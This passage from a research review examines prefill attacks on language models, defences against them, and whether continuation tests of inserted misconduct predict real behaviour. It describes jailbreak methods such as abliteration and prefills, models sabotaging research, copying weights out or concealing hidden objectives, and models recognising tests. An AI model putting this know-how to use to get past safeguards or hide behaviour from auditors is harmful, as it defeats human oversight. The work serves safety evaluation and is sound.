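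Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tried to make the protection in the weights harder to remove. Abliteration finds the refusal signal by comparing a model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Their training makes the two kinds of request overlap along the direction that separates those averages. At each layer, it reduces

$$d = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

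where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. If both variances are 1 and the averages move from 5 apart to 1 apart, $d$ falls from 12.5 to 0.5. Other parts of the loss preserve the model's normal answers and refusals, and train it to refuse after an agreeable opening that changes at every step.

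The researchers compared this method with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four weight-editing attacks and a prefill attack. The method had the best average score on a measure that combined safety and answer quality. They didn't test fine-tuning on harmful examples, which they treat as a separate threat. That attack has defeated most earlier protections, so they haven't yet answered the objection that users can retrain open models.

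### Which defences faced an attacker who adapts

A fair test lets the attacker know about the defence and change the attack in response. Few of these experiments did that for prefills:

| Defence | Where it acts | Prefill attack in the test | Attacks that adapted to the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Weights | Fixed openings | Suffix search, and later token choice |
| Attention penalty | Weights | Token choice | Token choice |
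| Staged training | Weights | Fixed 20-token openings | Three kinds of prompt attack |
| Consistency training | Weights | Fixed openings | None |
| INSEP | Weights | Agreeable openings | Weight editing |
| Any-Depth Alignment | Running software | Fixed, up to 2,500 tokens | None aimed at the check |
| J-Anchor | Running software | Fixed, up to 500 tokens | None |

The attention penalty faced the most demanding prefill test, because the attacker responded to the defended model's predictions at every token. But the penalty's designers had that attack in mind. An attack designed to get around the penalty would better test whether the resistance lasts.

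Kumar and colleagues ran three prompt attacks that searched for a new jailbreak against each trained model, and staged training helped against all of them. Across all five attacks (those three, the prefill attack and a suffix attack), the average success rate fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. This is good evidence that the training did more than teach the model to recognise certain openings. But the gain was very uneven, and for one of the three prompt attacks, the gain on Llama-3-8B was within the normal variation between training runs.

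Brugere and colleagues let the weight-editing attacker choose the layer and strength of the edit, and counted only the most effective edit that left the model coherent. Their prefill attacker had no comparable freedom. The results for consistency training, Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor, which include the lowest attack success rates of all, come from tests with prefills that the researchers wrote in advance.

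Those rates will probably rise when someone attacks the defences directly, as happened with recovery training once attackers could choose tokens. Open reasoning models also lost much of their resistance when researchers tailored prefills to them. A useful next test would count how many tries an attacker needs to get a complete harmful answer when allowed to resume after each refusal. The results so far show that training can stop many attackers who insert one opening and accept whatever follows, but none shows $r$ close enough to 1 to stop someone who has the weights and keeps trying.

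Resistance seems more likely to hold against full-turn prefill on hosted models, where the attacker can't choose tokens or resume in the middle of an answer. Claude Opus 5 almost never continued inserted sabotage in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The institute didn't search for the record most likely to make each model continue, so a determined attacker might do better. But an attacker limited to this interface needs a single run in which the model never refuses, and that would be hard to get on a long task even from a much less resistant model.

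## Whether prefill tests measure anything beyond themselves

Developers also run prefill tests on models that outsiders can't prefill, hoping to learn how those models behave without prefills. There is little reason to expect ordinary attack tests to show this. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, prefills eventually worked on nearly every request for both DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, although only DeepSeek-R1 answered most of the requests without prefills. The prefill results alone would have made the two models look equally unsafe.

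Continuation tests have a better claim to predict something, because sustained misconduct needs both a start and a continuation:

$$P(\text{sustained misconduct}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{continue} \mid \text{own start})$$

The test measures how often a model continues from an inserted start, so it can mislead in two ways. A model may fail in a situation that it would never get into on its own. In AISI's tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 continued sabotage 14 percent of the time but showed none when it started fresh. A model may also pass because it recognises that it didn't write the inserted text, yet behave worse after a start it did write. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of insertions and never continues those, but continues 20 percent of the rest. It scores 2 percent, the same as a model that recognises no insertions and continues 2 percent of them.

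### Separating recognition from refusal

Wang and colleagues, four of whom work at AISI, measured how often models recognise inserted text. They used trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model that stops when the text is harmful may simply object to the content. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions about such preferences, with seven rewordings of each, and the researchers kept only those on which the tested model chose the same option all seven times. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained. Of the 22 models whose responses could be tampered with, eight had enough stable preferences to test.

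The researchers then inserted text for or against the model's usual choice, as a partial-turn prefill, a full-turn prefill or the start of its reasoning. They counted resistance if the model's final position didn't match the inserted text. To measure detection, they told the model afterwards that some of its earlier text might not be its own, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement without any reasoning. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its preference:

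| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 missed most insertions, but it never flagged its own text as inserted, so its detections were reliable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on tampered and untampered text, was 55 to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

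These rates depend on how the researchers asked. With the most effective prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. Outsiders can't write in Claude's real reasoning, so the researchers put a visible reasoning marker in the answer instead. When they later asked the model to explain its judgements, 97 percent of its explanations for this condition cited an odd structure, mostly that marker. A cleaner insertion would probably have been harder to notice.

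Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. When another model reworded the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, while resistance barely changed. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold, while the odds of detection rose less than twofold. Part of that 32-fold increase comes from the test's design, since a model has no reason to resist text it agrees with. Still, the correlation between detection and resistance across all models and conditions was only 0.08.

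A smaller test, with 331 questions on ethics and on traits such as power-seeking, bears more directly on safety. With tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49 to 87 percent, but its balanced accuracy in detecting prefilled text fell from 67 to 53 percent, close to chance. When it objected openly, its responses cited a leading question or described the earlier text as its own mistake, and almost never described it as written by someone else.

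This is the best evidence that a model can pass a prefill test for the right reason. If recognition caused most of the resistance, the two should have risen together. But the test used short questions about values, and an agent halfway through a long task has many more clues that its record is artificial.

### The 88 percent figure and its missing control

To test longer tasks, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic records of agents engaged in misconduct such as copying model weights out of a company or sabotaging research. They cut each record off late in the misconduct and had a model write the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

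Afterwards, the researchers asked each model whether it had written the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not in 88 percent of cases. The experiment had no control, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the model recognizes such tests. A control would have required records of Opus 4.5 misbehaving this badly on its own, which the researchers had no practical way to get. Without those records, they couldn't tell how often the model would also deny misconduct that was its own.

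Their tests on harmless records, which included each model's own work, show why this matters. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful solutions to programming problems, as well as other models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as theirs if the task had succeeded. If models tend to disown failures, they may disown misconduct for a similar reason.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found some support for this explanation. They prefilled ten open-weight models into giving harmful answers, then asked each model whether it had meant to give that answer. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the answer 25.3 percent of the time on average. When they disowned it, they mostly cited policy, safety or a lack of intent.

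The researchers then abliterated six of the models, which nearly eliminated the gap between how often the models claimed prefilled answers as their own and how often they claimed natural ones. In the Qwen models, the gap also nearly disappeared when the inserted text was harmless, so these models were apparently reacting to the harm. The two Gemma models tested still distinguished harmless insertions from natural answers, and in several models a random edit of the same kind also narrowed the gap. Disapproval therefore explains much but not all of the disowning in these models, and Opus 4.5 may work differently.

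Software can also reveal an insertion. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the program that reloaded saved conversations added tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The tags didn't appear in the program's viewer, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags shifted its results on chat records by 24 percentage points, and on programming records by 8.5 points in the opposite direction.

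### What a model does when nobody asks

In an actual test, a model usually continues the conversation without being asked who wrote its earlier turns. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations, using several kinds of replacement, and gave the results to 14 models. Opus 4.6 was best at rating which turns were foreign when asked. But when told only to continue, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1 percent of its replies. An earlier forum post, *Prefill awareness*, by Africa, Souly and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, also found that models rarely show this ability unprompted.

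An insertion can affect a model even when the model doesn't remark on it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident of one. They had five chat models each read answers written by all five. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own text. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B didn't show this pattern, so the effect seems to come from later training.

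They also found that Llama-3.1-70B settles on a topic before it writes its first token. When asked to pick any food, it mostly chose the same one. When the researchers started its answer with a different food, its entropy stayed higher for the rest of the answer. The model could also report the prefill when asked, but through a separate mechanism that became active only just before it gave its verdict.

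Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. This is a real problem for continuation tests, but their results don't show which way it biases the tests. A less certain model might be more likely to drop the misconduct, or it might just be more erratic. They also used simple prompts and tested only models well behind the best current ones.

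### Whether resistance makes a model harder to test

Testers insert text because it can bring out what a model normally hides. According to *Spilling the Beans*, earlier researchers used prefills to get DeepSeek-R1 to reveal political topics it avoids, and to recover hints of another model's hidden objective. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained to keep a constraint secret. For each of nine openings that began to state the constraint, the model's completions scored 98 to 100 percent on how closely they matched it.

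A model that had learned to ignore inserted text might not complete those sentences, and testers would then lose a useful tool. None of these studies tests whether safety training against prefill attacks has this effect. The closest evidence is in *AuditBench* (2026), in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. They attacked the models with prompts and prefills until their outputs revealed these behaviours, rewrote those outputs to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten versions.

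After this training, the models confessed far less often, even to new prompts and prefills. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts across all the models. With a tool that generated many varied prefills, it succeeded in 51.6 percent. But the tool gave little advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

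So training can make prefills less useful to a tester. But this training taught concealment directly, while safety training teaches a model to stop helping with a harmful request. A model that has learned this might still finish a sentence about its own objectives. The risk probably depends on the safety training method. Recovery training covers only harmful requests, so prefills that seek confessions may still work. Training a model to answer as if the prefill weren't there seems more likely to make them less effective, if the behavior generalizes beyond the harmful requests used in training.

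The evidence so far does not suggest that models that resist prefill attacks are also better at spotting tests, which is a related worry. Training models to detect prefills can even weaken their resistance. When Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to disown prefilled answers, prefill attacks became more successful against most of them, by up to 28.6 percentage points. The models also got no better at answering a differently worded question about tampering.

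Rivera and Africa (2025) got a similar result with a different intervention in *Steering Awareness*. They trained models to detect when someone had altered their internal activity. The models learned to detect up to 95.5 percent of alterations involving new concepts, but on a set of factual questions, the alterations swayed them 4 to 25 percentage points more than before the training.

A developer who wants to keep testing with prefills could save a copy of the model from before the resistance training and test that as well. The copy would show tendencies the model already had at that point, but not any that later training added.

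### Making the tests more realistic

Wang and colleagues advise testers to report detection and resistance separately, because a single score doesn't show why a model passed. They also want developers to measure prefill awareness before release. Because of the hidden tags, they recommend checking the raw text the model receives, not just what the testing software displays.

The most effective way to make the insertions realistic was to have the tested model write them itself, imitating five of its own normal answers. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent in the three positions to 6, 0 and 0 percent. Resistance also fell, but by less, so the original test had made the model look somewhat harder to sway than it was. This method is harder to apply to serious misconduct, because a well-trained model may refuse to write the record the tester needs.

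### An experiment that would settle more of the question

The best evidence that inserted turns can predict real behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed a reply and had a new model write it. The older model's earlier replies stayed in place, so each was a full-turn prefill for the new model. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour in real use.

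OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast of a behaviour's rate was off by a factor of 1.5, including similar forecasts for earlier releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecasts were no better on average across all 20 behaviours than assuming no change from the previous model, though they usually beat that assumption for behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

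Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. To isolate the effect of the older conversations, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply in conversations begun by GPT-5.2 and in others begun by GPT-5.4. Without the software problems, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. Ordinary inserted turns therefore seem to distort behaviour only modestly, at least between similar models. But continuation tests insert misconduct, and these conversations weren't chosen for containing it.

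A similar experiment could test continuation scores directly:

1. Choose a kind of misconduct that models commit often enough to count, such as cheating on programming tests, and several models that differ in how often they do it.
2. Run each model on the same tasks with nothing inserted, and save every run in which it starts to misbehave.
3. Restart those runs just after the misconduct began. Do the same with matched runs in which another model wrote the bad start, and with others in which the text imitates the tested model.
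4. Use the continuation scores to predict how often new models will misbehave without any insertion, and check the predictions after release.

The third step would supply the control that the 88 percent figure lacks and show whether models treat their own bad starts differently from inserted ones. The fourth would show whether the scores add anything to measuring how often a model misbehaves unprompted.

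The fourth step may be impractical for sabotage, the behaviour that AISI worries about most. If one model sabotaged 1 task in 10,000 and another sabotaged 2 in 10,000, a tester would need about 235,000 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of telling them apart at the usual significance level. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A researcher could instead train models to sabotage at known rates and check whether continuation tests rank them correctly, although these models may not behave like ones that developed the tendency on their own.

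The same approach could test whether training a model to resist prefills hides its other behaviours. A researcher could take models with known hidden behaviours, like those in AuditBench, and train one copy of each to resist harmful prefills and another on the same amount of ordinary safety data. If investigators found the hidden behaviour less often in the resistant copies, but both sets of copies showed it equally often in normal use, the resistance training would have made the models harder to test without making them safer.
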